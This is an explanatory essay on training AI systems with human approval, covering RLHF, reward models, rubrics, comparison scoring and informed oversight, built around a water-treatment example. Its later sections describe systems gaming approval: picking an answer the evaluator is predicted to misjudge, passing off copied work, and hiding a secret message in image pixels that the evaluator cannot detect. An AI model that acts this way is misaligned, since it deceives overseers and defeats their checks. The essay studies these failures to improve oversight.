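# Rewarding AI systems for answers that people approve of: judging quality and missing hidden harm

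## What does it mean to reward a system for answers people approve of?

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from approval. A system answers a request, an evaluator reads and scores the answer, and training adjusts the system to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator may be one person, a team, or a person assisted by software. Developers use this method for tasks such as summarising a long document or drafting a plan, where people can often recognise success but nobody can write a formula for it in advance.

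The method has two weaknesses. People can often say which of two answers is better without being able to say how good either one is, and they can give a high score to an answer whose harm they don't detect. Both weaknesses concern the gap between approval and true value. Approval, or R(a), is the score an evaluator gives answer a based on what they can see. True value, or V(a), is how good the answer would be by the evaluator's own standards if they knew all its properties and consequences. The evaluator cares about V(a), but training uses R(a) because that is the score a developer can record.

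Since V(a) uses the evaluator's own standards, a gap between V(a) and the evaluator's score reflects a mistake about the answer, not a disagreement about values. Two people who want different things from the same answer have different V(a), and which of them the system should serve is a separate question. Nobody can fully compute V(a) for any but the simplest answers, so it can help us think about training but can't be an input to it. The score can be too high or too low. For example, an evaluator who overlooks a merit will score a good answer too low.

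### An example: the cheaper water

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a plan to cut the cost of treating its drinking water. An official in the water department scores the answers from 0 to 10. Plan A switches to a cheaper chemical. It reads well, its arithmetic is correct, and it would save the city money from the first month. The official gives it a 9. But the new chemical also makes the water slightly more corrosive. In the older districts, the water slowly corrodes old pipes, which begin to leach lead two years later. If the official had known this, she would have given the plan a 1. So R(A) = 9 and V(A) = 1, and the lead is a hidden harm, meaning a bad consequence that the evaluator does not detect when judging.

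Plan B renegotiates the supply contracts and moves some of the pumping to the night, when electricity costs less. It saves half as much and damages nothing. The official gives it a 7, which is the right score. A training process that learns from her scores will make plans like A more likely than plans like B. This can happen even if the system intends no harm and has no information about the pipes.

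### The three steps of RLHF

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text and other data. Post-training then refines the model. Since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, which gives the model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. When the feedback comes from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually has three steps.

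1. Evaluators look at answers to a set of requests and record their judgements. A judgement may be an absolute rating, which scores one answer on its own, or a comparison between two answers.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. For a given request and answer it returns a number, R̂(a), which estimates the score the evaluator would have given. (Where the judgements are comparisons, a standard formula turns them into scores.)
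3. The system produces a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so as to raise the average R̂(a). At this point the training process is an optimiser: it searches for the answers that score highest on a measure.

The reward model saves human labour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the approach as a research programme at DeepMind. They observe that reinforcement learning can need weeks of real-time play to master a single Atari game, so a person could not practically comment on every move. In their version the steps run at the same time, and users keep giving feedback while the system learns. They also see an advantage in keeping the learned objective separate from the system that pursues it, because developers can then ask whether each one matches what the user wants.

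That separation helps in locating errors. The distance between what the training process sees and what the evaluator cares about splits into two parts:

R̂(a) − V(a) = [R̂(a) − R(a)] + [R(a) − V(a)]

The term R̂(a) − R(a) is the reward model's error in predicting the evaluator, and more judgements or a better model can shrink it. The term R(a) − V(a) is the evaluator's own error. Better prediction doesn't reduce this error, because a reward model that predicted the water official perfectly would still give Plan A the official's score of 9.

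Leike and colleagues base their programme on two assumptions: that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. They note that evaluating the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than answering it, although asking for an explanation as well usually restores the evaluator's advantage. The water plan raises a different problem. Its outcome is easy to evaluate, since a laboratory can measure the lead in a glass of tap water, but the official has only a proposal. To evaluate it, she has to work out what it would do to several decades' worth of pipes, which may be no easier than devising a good plan herself.

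### Human judgements, AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

In 2025 and 2026, human judgement is one of several sources of feedback used to train AI systems. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) alongside two other forms of reinforcement learning for post-training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can, for example, compare a result with a known solution. Reinforcement learning with rubrics as rewards extends training to open-ended tasks, where an answer is rarely simply right or wrong.

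Even when answers can be checked automatically, a developer still has to decide what to reward and how much. A developer may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites 2026 publications from Microsoft's AI team and from Xiaomi on this point. So even in mathematics, the reward depends partly on someone's judgment of what makes a good answer.

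A rubric is a set of criteria for judging answers to a particular request, and each criterion names one aspect of quality, such as factual correctness or tone. Another language model, acting as judge, gives the answer a credit between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the training software uses the weighted average as the reward. A rubric for the water request might have three criteria: the size of the saving (weight 5), compliance with water-quality rules at the treatment works (weight 4) and clarity of the steps (weight 2). Plan A gets full credit on all three and scores 11/11, or 1. Plan B gets half credit for its smaller saving and full credit on the other two, so it scores 8.5/11, or about 0.77. If the rubric also includes the effect on old pipes, with weight 5, Plan A gets no credit for it and drops to 11/16, about 0.69, while Plan B gets full credit and rises to 13.5/16, about 0.84. The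 ranking therefore depends on whether anyone thought of the pipes when writing the rubric, and on whether the judge can tell from the text of Plan A that it fails on that criterion.

Where the criteria and the judge's standards come from varies a good deal between published methods:

- In *RankBuffer* (2026), an AI model sees each request together with seven answers in order from best to worst. It writes three to five criteria with whole-number weights from 1 to 5, and these stay fixed for the whole of training.
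- *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubric and the model that judges. The aim is for the judge, using the rubric, to pick the same answer as a recorded preference between two answers.
- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a related idea to the long reports that AI research agents write, and learns its rubrics from human preferences.
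- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mixes criteria that software can check with fuzzier ones. Several leading AI models score sample answers, and the judge learns to reproduce the median of their scores on each criterion, which reduces the noise from any single model.

In most of these designs, preferences between answers still set the standard, though less directly than in plain RLHF. In the last one, the judge's immediate target is the opinion of other AI models. Taking the median of their opinions helps when one model makes a mistake, but not when all of them overlook the same thing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges the general drawback of rubrics, which is that they make the reward depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

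None of these research papers establishes what mixture a large company uses for its main models, and much of that information is not public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, though the comparison is rough because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most three of the 34 questions about how a company builds its model. Those questions cover, among other things, what instructions a company gives the people who produce its training data and what it pays them.

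Roughly half the companies adequately described the stages of training and the objective at each stage. That was fewer than in earlier editions, although the questions on this topic had changed little. Only IBM released code that would let outsiders train and run its model. Bengio and colleagues also report that public knowledge of how developers build most advanced models is limited, and accept that companies sometimes have trade secrets to protect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reward for many leading models came from people and how much came from AI judges or automatic checks.

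### Approval, outcomes and predictions of approval

Discussions of this kind of training often run together three different arrangements.

A system rewarded for approval gets its score before anyone acts on its answer. Plan A gets its 9 when the official reads it, and what later happens to the pipes has no effect on the training.

Rewarding the outcome means waiting until the answer has had its effects and then scoring those effects. If the city adopted Plan A and the reward came after three years, with lead tests included, the plan would score badly. If the reward came after one year, or if nobody tested for lead, the plan would look like a success. Outcome rewards therefore depend on when someone measures the effects and which ones they measure. Some automatic checks on computer code come close to rewarding outcomes, because running a program against a test produces a small outcome within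 seconds.

An approval-directed agent need not receive a score at all. In *Approval directed agents*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating R\*(a) that Hugh would give each available action a if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R\*(a)]. Hugh may never actually rate the action.

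Arthur differs from a system trained with RLHF, which may not predict anyone's approval. RLHF determines which behaviour earns reward, but not how the trained system chooses its actions. Christiano argues that if a blind search selected agents that maximised reported approval in tests, they might not keep doing so elsewhere, just as evolution has not made humans reliably maximise their own reproduction. He also contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises the reward it receives. In his view, Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's ratings, because Arthur acts on a forecast of the rating and gains nothing by changing it.

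For the water plan, R\*(A) could well be lower than the official's 9. Hugh's long consideration is hypothetical, so we can imagine him having assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. With enough of these, he would presumably find the lead. Arthur must still correctly predict that Hugh would find it.

### Oracles and overseers

Much of this setup comes from an older proposal, the "oracle" AI, which only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, and judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In the city example, the system likewise proposes a water plan and the official decides what to do with it. An oracle still needs a standard for good answers, and human approval is an obvious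 candidate.

In 2014, Christiano began writing about approval as an alternative to building machines that pursue goals of their own. If a designer gives a powerful agent the wrong goal, the agent may resist correction. Christiano argues in *Approval directed agents* that mistakes about approval would do less damage. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would behave in a half-hearted way, and people would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of concealing it. This argument is persuasive for an overseer who is careless about everything, but weaker for the water official, who is careful and misses one thing. Nothing about Plan A looks half-hearted, so nobody would notice the problem until the lead appears.

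The essay does consider that Hugh might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take such actions. Christiano proposes that Arthur's internal reasoning steps also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur never sets out to look for Hugh's mistakes. He says probably the most important question to follow up is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour arising internally.

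The design also limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. He takes an action only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh, so his decisions can be no better than the less capable of the two could judge. In chess, he would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and these may lose. Christiano hopes to raise this limit by giving Hugh more time and help, having him rate very small decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, and letting each agent help oversee a more capable successor.

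Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Christiano imagines that Arthur comes to a bridge he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. One remedy is for Hugh to rate the action on what Arthur knew, and to mark him down for crossing without being sure. Another is to let the ratings reflect how much is at stake. If a needless wait gets 0.995 and a collapse gets 0, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has about 0.995, so Arthur waits. The best action is the same under both schemes, whether the bridge holds or falls, but Arthur's choice changes because the second set of ratings also reflects how much worse the other action would be.

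## Can people judge how good an answer is, or only which of two is better?

The water official gave Plan A a 9 and Plan B a 7. She has no instrument for measuring a plan's quality, and on another day she might give an 8 and a 5. Paul Christiano illustrates the difficulty with the question of whether Alice should drink a cup of coffee. An evaluator could estimate how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtract one estimate from the other. But both estimates depend on her health, work and family, which he can only guess at and which affect her happiness far more than the coffee does.

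Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100, each estimate is typically off by 10 points, and the coffee actually adds 0.1 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates is typically off by about 14 points (10 × √2), or 140 times the coffee's effect. He would need to average about 20,000 pairs of estimates to shrink the error to the size of that effect.

He would do better to ask whether Alice is tired and whether the coffee will keep her awake tonight. He can ignore everything that would be the same either way. If the estimates for the two options each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between the estimates is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1. Christiano hopes that direct comparisons work like this, with an error that depends on how much the two options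 differ and not on what they have in common. This presumably helps more with two water plans that share most of their steps than with two that have little in common.

### How stable are people's ratings?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked whether people give similar scores to similar items in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful requests are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

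In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main text gives 136 of 683 (20%), but a robustness check in the appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold, so the PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The median evaluator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so a few careless people don't explain the problem.

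Some of the inconsistencies are extreme. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a polite greeting. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. The researchers also read 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion, 14 to an opinion formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations of other people's scores.

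The PluriHarms figure may overstate how unstable ratings are, because nobody in that dataset rated the same request twice. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests. In four pairs, the team judged one request to be more harmful than the other, so some of the 240 differences in ratings may reflect real differences in harm. In the three pairs that the team considered equivalent, 16.7% of the double ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is better evidence of instability, though a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

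Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms evaluators gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent evaluators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, they simulate panels of five people and find that the verdict changes for 17 requests when the panels contain only the more consistent half.

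For this part of the study, the team measured a person's inconsistency by comparing how much their scores varied across different requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across requests chosen at random. Someone who correctly scores one privacy request as worse than another will therefore look less consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering such people out would produce a better reward model.

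All these figures concern absolute ratings, so they support Christiano's doubts about scores but do not test his hope for comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two answers can be a more direct task than rating them, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also cite older experiments in which people chose option A over option B and then gave B the higher score. Switching from ratings to comparisons can therefore change which option people favor, as well as reduce noise.

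### Comparisons as a contest between two proposers

Christiano's remedy is to have the evaluator compare two answers, a and b, and report a number, C(a, b). The number is positive if a is better and negative if a is worse, and its size can show by how much. It must be antisymmetric, meaning that C(a, b) = −C(b, a). Training then becomes a game in which two agents each propose an answer. The agent that proposed a receives C(a, b) as its reward, and the agent that proposed b receives C(b, a). The rewards add up to zero, so one agent can gain only at the other's expense.

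At an equilibrium of this game, neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. If one answer beats all the others, both agents propose it. There may be no such answer, because comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three officials rank three plans from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Each official is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

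If majority vote decides the comparisons and every win counts the same, then at equilibrium each agent proposes each of the three plans a third of the time. No plan beats that mixture on average. If there is also a plan W that loses to all three, neither agent ever proposes it at equilibrium, because the mixture does better than W whatever the other agent proposes.

The equilibrium therefore guarantees that the system does nothing unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. Plan X can still be chosen although it loses to Z, because Z loses to Y. A better plan doesn't affect the outcome if neither agent thinks of it, and harm doesn't affect the outcome if neither answer reveals it, because the evaluator doesn't take it into account when comparing them. If every available plan is bad, the system can choose the least bad one and still satisfy the guarantee.

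### The missing zero point

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer a has a score r_a, and the probability that an evaluator prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

An answer that scores 3 wins 88% of the time against one that scores 1, and so does an answer that scores −7 against one that scores −9. Nobody can tell from the comparisons whether the official was choosing between two good plans or between two that would poison people.

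Anyone fitting the Bradley-Terry model has to set the overall level of the scores by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores add up to zero. Zero is then the average score of the answers in the pool, so in a pool of harmful answers the less harmful ones get positive scores.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the unknown constant can differ from one request to the next, so a score of 5 on one request and 2 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. It recommends testing a reward model on comparisons left out of its training and on the behaviour that results from using it, and warns against treating the model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

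The missing constant doesn't affect which answer to a request scores highest, because adding 10 to every score doesn't change the ranking. It matters when someone has to decide whether the highest-scoring answer is good enough to use.

Circular preferences cause a different problem, because no set of scores in the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them. The score differences around a circle must add up to zero: (r_X − r_Y) + (r_Y − r_Z) + (r_Z − r_X) = 0. Each two-to-one majority among the three officials corresponds to a difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so matching their votes would require the differences to add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three plans the same score.

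*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly only when every such sum is zero, and argues that evaluators whose attention varies between comparisons will generally violate this condition. But a good fit doesn't prove that evaluators judged carefully. If inattentive evaluators consistently favour short answers or familiar formats, the model can fit their choices perfectly and learn to treat those features as signs of quality.

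### Letting the evaluator reject every answer

One repair is to include "give no answer" among the options every time. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let evaluators reject all the answers on offer, and they fix the score of rejection at zero. With two answers, the probability of choosing a becomes exp(r_a) / (1 + exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)), where the 1 stands for rejection. This separates the two cases that ordinary comparisons confuse:

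| Scores of the two answers | First beats second in a plain comparison | Evaluator chooses the first | Evaluator chooses the second | Evaluator rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 88% | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| −7 and −9 | 88% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 99.9% |

Rho and Lee tested the idea on a system that writes several answers and uses the one with the highest score. In the standard version, more than twice as many unacceptable answers got through when the system wrote 32 answers instead of one. Their version writes answers in small batches, stops when one scores above a threshold, and can decline to answer if none does. In experiments on the sentiment of film reviews, it reduced these failures by 70% when the researchers tuned it for reliability. When they tuned it for speed instead, it ran over 22% faster.

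In this method, a score of zero marks the evaluator's own threshold for a good enough answer to the request. Rho and Lee expect people to demand more of an answer to a factual question than of a piece of creative writing, and their model doesn't estimate the threshold separately. A positive score therefore means that this person considers the answer good enough for this request, and two positive scores on different requests may reflect very different standards.

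Giving no answer can also cause harm. A person who asks what to do about an overdose may be worse off with no answer than with a mediocre one, so a score of zero on that request does not mean there was no harm.

The threshold may also depend on which other answers are shown. Rho and Lee assume it doesn't, which they call a tolerable approximation. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) compared several models of how people choose when they may also choose nothing. Depending on the statistical criterion, a standard model fitted best for 75 or 60 of 100 menus. Models in which the value of choosing nothing depends on the menu fitted best for 18 or 34. Rho and Lee's assumption therefore looks reasonable for most choices but not all. Whether or not the threshold moves, the water official would have preferred Plan A to no plan, because she didn't know about the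 lead.

### How much better?

Even with a zero point, a system needs to know the size of a difference. Arthur drove across Christiano's bridge, which had a 1% chance of collapse, when Hugh's ratings showed only which action was best. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for waiting and −1000 for a collapse. Driving then has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01, so Arthur waits. The exact score for a collapse hardly matters, since any score below −9 would make him wait.

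A system trained on comparisons that record only the winner would send Arthur across the bridge again. Suppose evaluators who know the condition of each bridge compare driving with waiting on many similar bridges. Driving wins 99% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score advantage of ln 99, about 4.6. That advantage would be the same whether a collapse meant wet shoes or a death.

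Evaluators therefore need a unit for measuring how much better one action is than another, and Christiano suggests money. An evaluator could say how many dollars would make up for getting the worse action. Since a dollar matters less to someone who already has many, he prefers to ask what probability of swapping one action for the other is worth one dollar. If a 1-in-50 chance of getting Plan B instead of Plan A is worth a dollar to the official, she values the swap at 50 dollars.

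The choice of yardstick can affect what the system does. Suppose the system measures value in dollars and assigns a small probability to its overseer deciding that dollars are worthless. If that happened, every decision would be worth an enormous number of dollars, so this possibility would dominate the system's choices. Christiano therefore recommends a yardstick with a stable value, perhaps a mixture such as a minute of the user's time plus 0.1% of a day's income. When one system serves many users, the yardstick also determines how much each user's interests count. If the yardstick is dollars, a rich user's interests count for more because that user would pay more for the same improvement.

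Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that some measure of how much better one answer is than another is necessary. For example, one version of a system might answer a medical question better, while another version answers a question of style better. Two developers agree on which answer to each question is better, but one cares mostly about the medical question and the other mostly about style. Their comparisons will be identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must select the same version for both developers, and it will be the wrong version for one of them.

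The proof is about the size of differences, and a zero point would not help. Whitfill and Slocum also show that adding a different constant to the scores on each request does not change how the versions rank, as long as the differences are all on the same scale.

The researchers then asked five evaluators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for over 25,000 pairs of answers, and adjusted for how freely each person spent. The evaluators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than picking the better answer. In one experiment, evaluators judged answers to three requests and then said which of two systems they preferred overall. Training on the stated prices favoured the preferred system in 90% of 401 trials, against 83% for a standard method that learns only from comparisons. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

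In full training on the real judgements, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each case was weighted by its stated price, the price-based method led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but it did worse where the difference was in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is the pattern one would hope for from a method that gives more weight to important cases. However, the evaluators never paid anything, so the prices are a kind of rating, and people may state them carelessly.

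*ResponseRank* (2025) needs no prices, only groups of comparisons ranked by strength of preference. It trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. Where there is no information about strength, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry.

Rare decisions with high stakes are harder still. Suppose one decision in a million is worth $10,000 to get right and each of the others is worth one cent. The big decision is then worth about as much as all the small ones combined, so training ought to give equal attention to both. But a training run of 10,000 random decisions would have only a 1% chance of including a big one.

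Christiano suggests showing the system high-stakes decisions more often and shrinking their rewards to compensate. If half of the training cases were high-stakes decisions, each would appear 500,000 times as often as it should, so its $10,000 reward would shrink to two cents. The low-stakes decisions would appear half as often as they should, so their rewards would double to two cents. Every case would then carry a similar reward, and the totals would still be right.

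To do this, a developer must know which decisions are important, and a record of wins and losses doesn't show that. There must also be enough examples to learn from. Simulations can supply some, but Christiano doesn't think anyone really knows how to cope with decisions that are both very rare and very important.

### What happens when developers pool comparisons

Most reward models learn from many people's judgements, and developers usually don't tell the model who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability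 that it beats the others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Low-income students benefit greatly from information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while high-income students would rather read something else. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points each from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 point each. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of users prefer the answer without the information, so training on these comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

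The bridge example has the same structure, but instead of students it has 99 bridges that hold and one that falls. In both cases, many small preferences prevail over a few large ones because there are more of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this doesn't always happen. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, comparisons rank answers by their average value. In general, however, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, whereas fitting a model to numerical scores does recover it. Absolute ratings therefore have an advantage here if the numbers mean something, which the evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms gives reason to doubt. Averages also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous. Under Borda count, people can sometimes get their way by misreporting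 their preferences.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which half the judgements were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The test used pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. The new model preferred it in 13.4% when it scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. On harmless requests, the new model was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness than the ordinary one (66.2% against 68.2%).

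### Grading one answer at a time

Rubrics and AI judges go back to absolute ratings, which don't require a second answer for comparison. But a rubric score of zero means only that an answer earned no credit, and no point on the scale separates helpful answers from harmful ones. Plan A scored about 0.69 even on the rubric that covered old pipes, because credit for savings and clarity made up for the danger from lead. A city that accepted every plan above 0.5 would have accepted it. A developer could instead reject any plan that endangers drinking water, regardless of its other merits. That would set a real limit, but someone would first have to think of the danger and decide how much risk is too much.

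A scale from 0 to 1 also makes it hard to express high stakes. If we fit the bridge ratings into that range, a collapse gets 0, waiting gets 0.9999 and a safe crossing gets 1. Ordinary differences in quality, like the one between waiting and crossing safely, then take up a ten-thousandth of the scale. If the judge's scores vary by even a hundredth, the noise hides these differences, as it hid the effect of Alice's coffee.

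Rubrics often come from comparisons, so most rubric scoring still has trouble establishing how good an answer is, rather than just which of two is better. If all seven ranked answers behind a RankBuffer rubric are harmful, the criteria may capture only what makes one less harmful than another. When a judge is trained to match recorded preferences, many different sets of absolute scores would reproduce those preferences, so the training doesn't determine how high or low the scores should be overall. Bradley–Terry has the same limitation.

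Safety labels come closer to providing a real zero point. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a model of harmfulness on comparisons and also had evaluators label each answer as safe or unsafe. Each label works like a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a score of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparisons still force the model to treat one of two harmless answers as worse, so it uses only the labels to train a model that grades each answer on its own. In two published examples, the older model gave safe answers harm scores of 0.80 and 0.70, which counted as unsafe, while the new one gave them 0.05 and 0.35. These examples were chosen to show the older model's errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often either model is wrong.

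The boundary between safe and unsafe answers is meaningful if evaluators agree on what "unsafe" means. An answer's distance from that boundary is harder to interpret, because a model trained on yes-or-no labels learns how likely an answer is to be labeled "unsafe", not how severe the harm would be. An answer that would almost certainly cause minor harm can score 0.9, while one that might cause a catastrophe can score 0.3.

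An outside standard, such as the legal limit for lead in tap water, can give a criterion a firmer zero point. An AI judge or an official can apply that limit directly to a laboratory result, but if they had only the text of Plan A, they would first have to predict the result.

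## How can an answer win approval and still do harm?

The official who reads Plan A has to predict what it will do to the city's pipes, and she may be wrong. Her mistakes do little damage to the training if nobody can predict which plans she will misjudge, because the system's best way to win her approval is then to propose plans that seem good given everything it knows. Her mistakes become a problem when the system can predict that she will like a bad plan.

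Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, turns this into a condition: the evaluator's score must be an efficient estimate of true value relative to the system. Let I stand for everything the system knows, in the sense of any information that affects which answer it produces, whether or not it could put that information into words. The condition is then:

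E[R(a) | I] = E[V(a) | I] for every answer a

When this holds, predicting approval is the same as predicting true value, and a system that picks the answer with the highest expected approval also picks the one with the highest expected true value. (A gap of the same size for every answer would do no harm.)

Christiano illustrates the condition with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the system's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. The evaluator has the same evidence and also runs a test that points to the right box 80% of the time. If the test points to A, her confidence in A rises to about 90%. If it points to B, her confidence in A falls to about 37%. Before the test, the system can calculate that there is a 62% chance it will point to A. Her expected confidence in A is therefore 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70, which equals the system's own estimate.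 The two are equal whenever the evaluator has all the system's information and reasons correctly from it.

Now suppose box A is labeled "diamond", and the evaluator believes that such labels are right 90% of the time. The system has seen someone swap the labels, so it can tell that A is empty. It predicts that the evaluator will still give A a 90% chance of holding the diamond. If the system chooses by expected approval, it will pick A.

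### Why a cleverer evaluator may not be enough

A professor may know far more than a student about every subject in the student's essay and still not know that he copied it. An AI system can have the same advantage over a more intelligent evaluator, because the computation that produced an answer is evidence about the answer, and the evaluator may not have access to it. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the problem of closing this gap, so that the evaluator can judge an answer using all the relevant information the system has.

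A system can also pick up knowledge in training that its evaluator lacks. As training adjusts it over many examples, it may come to rely on patterns that nobody has written down. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested to Christiano that this might be a difference in memory, since the system retains something from all its past training while the evaluator starts fresh with each answer. In that case, one could give the evaluator the training data. Christiano replied that access to the data is a reason to think the problem may be solvable, but doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will learn as much from it as the system did.

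For informed oversight, the evaluator needs to know the facts the system is using, but can be ignorant of much of its machinery. Christiano's example is linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the line by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that the person who ran it lacks.

### The copied painting

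Christiano's standard case is a system that has to draw an original picture. It takes an existing picture, changes some details and hands in the result. This is a bad answer if originality matters a great deal. The system needed only one source to make the copy, but the evaluator would have to compare the result with every existing picture to check that it is original.

If the system looked up a particular painting while it was working, the evaluator could easily detect the copying from a record of what it looked up. But the system may have memorised the painting during training, storing the image across millions of numerical settings inside the model. In that case, there would be no lookup to record.

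Changing the training method doesn't necessarily help. One alternative to approval is imitation, in which a second model distinguishes the system's pictures from a human artist's, and the system earns reward when its pictures pass as the artist's. The second model also has to recognise a derivative picture without information about its source. Developers can't give it access to the system's internals, because that would immediately reveal which pictures the system had made. Another alternative is to infer a reward function from a skilled person's behaviour. But if that function scores the system's work, it has the same difficulty with a copied picture as the evaluator had.

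### Proofs of quality and proofs of badness

Arbital gives four more cases, all of which depend on an answer being easy to produce and hard to check.

In one example, the system fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and the answer is good if someone could extend it to a complete solution. The puzzle must have many solutions, because an ordinary newspaper Sudoku has only one, which a clever evaluator could find and compare with the system's answer. When there are many, the evaluator can find some of them, but most won't match the part that the system filled in, so they don't show whether that part can be completed.

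The second case is a request for a picture of a cat with no secret message in it. A system could hide a message by changing the brightness of individual pixels too slightly for anyone looking at the picture to notice. At one binary digit per pixel, a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has room for about 125,000 characters. The evaluator can't tell a picture with a message from one without, so she has to give both the same score, and training doesn't penalize the hidden message.

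The remaining cases use a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a widely used example, turns any input into a string of 256 binary digits. In one version, the system must produce a string that is the function's output for some input beginning with three ones. In the other, it must produce a string that is *not* the output for any short input beginning with three ones. The evaluator can't tell whether a string meets either requirement by looking at it, however intelligent she is.

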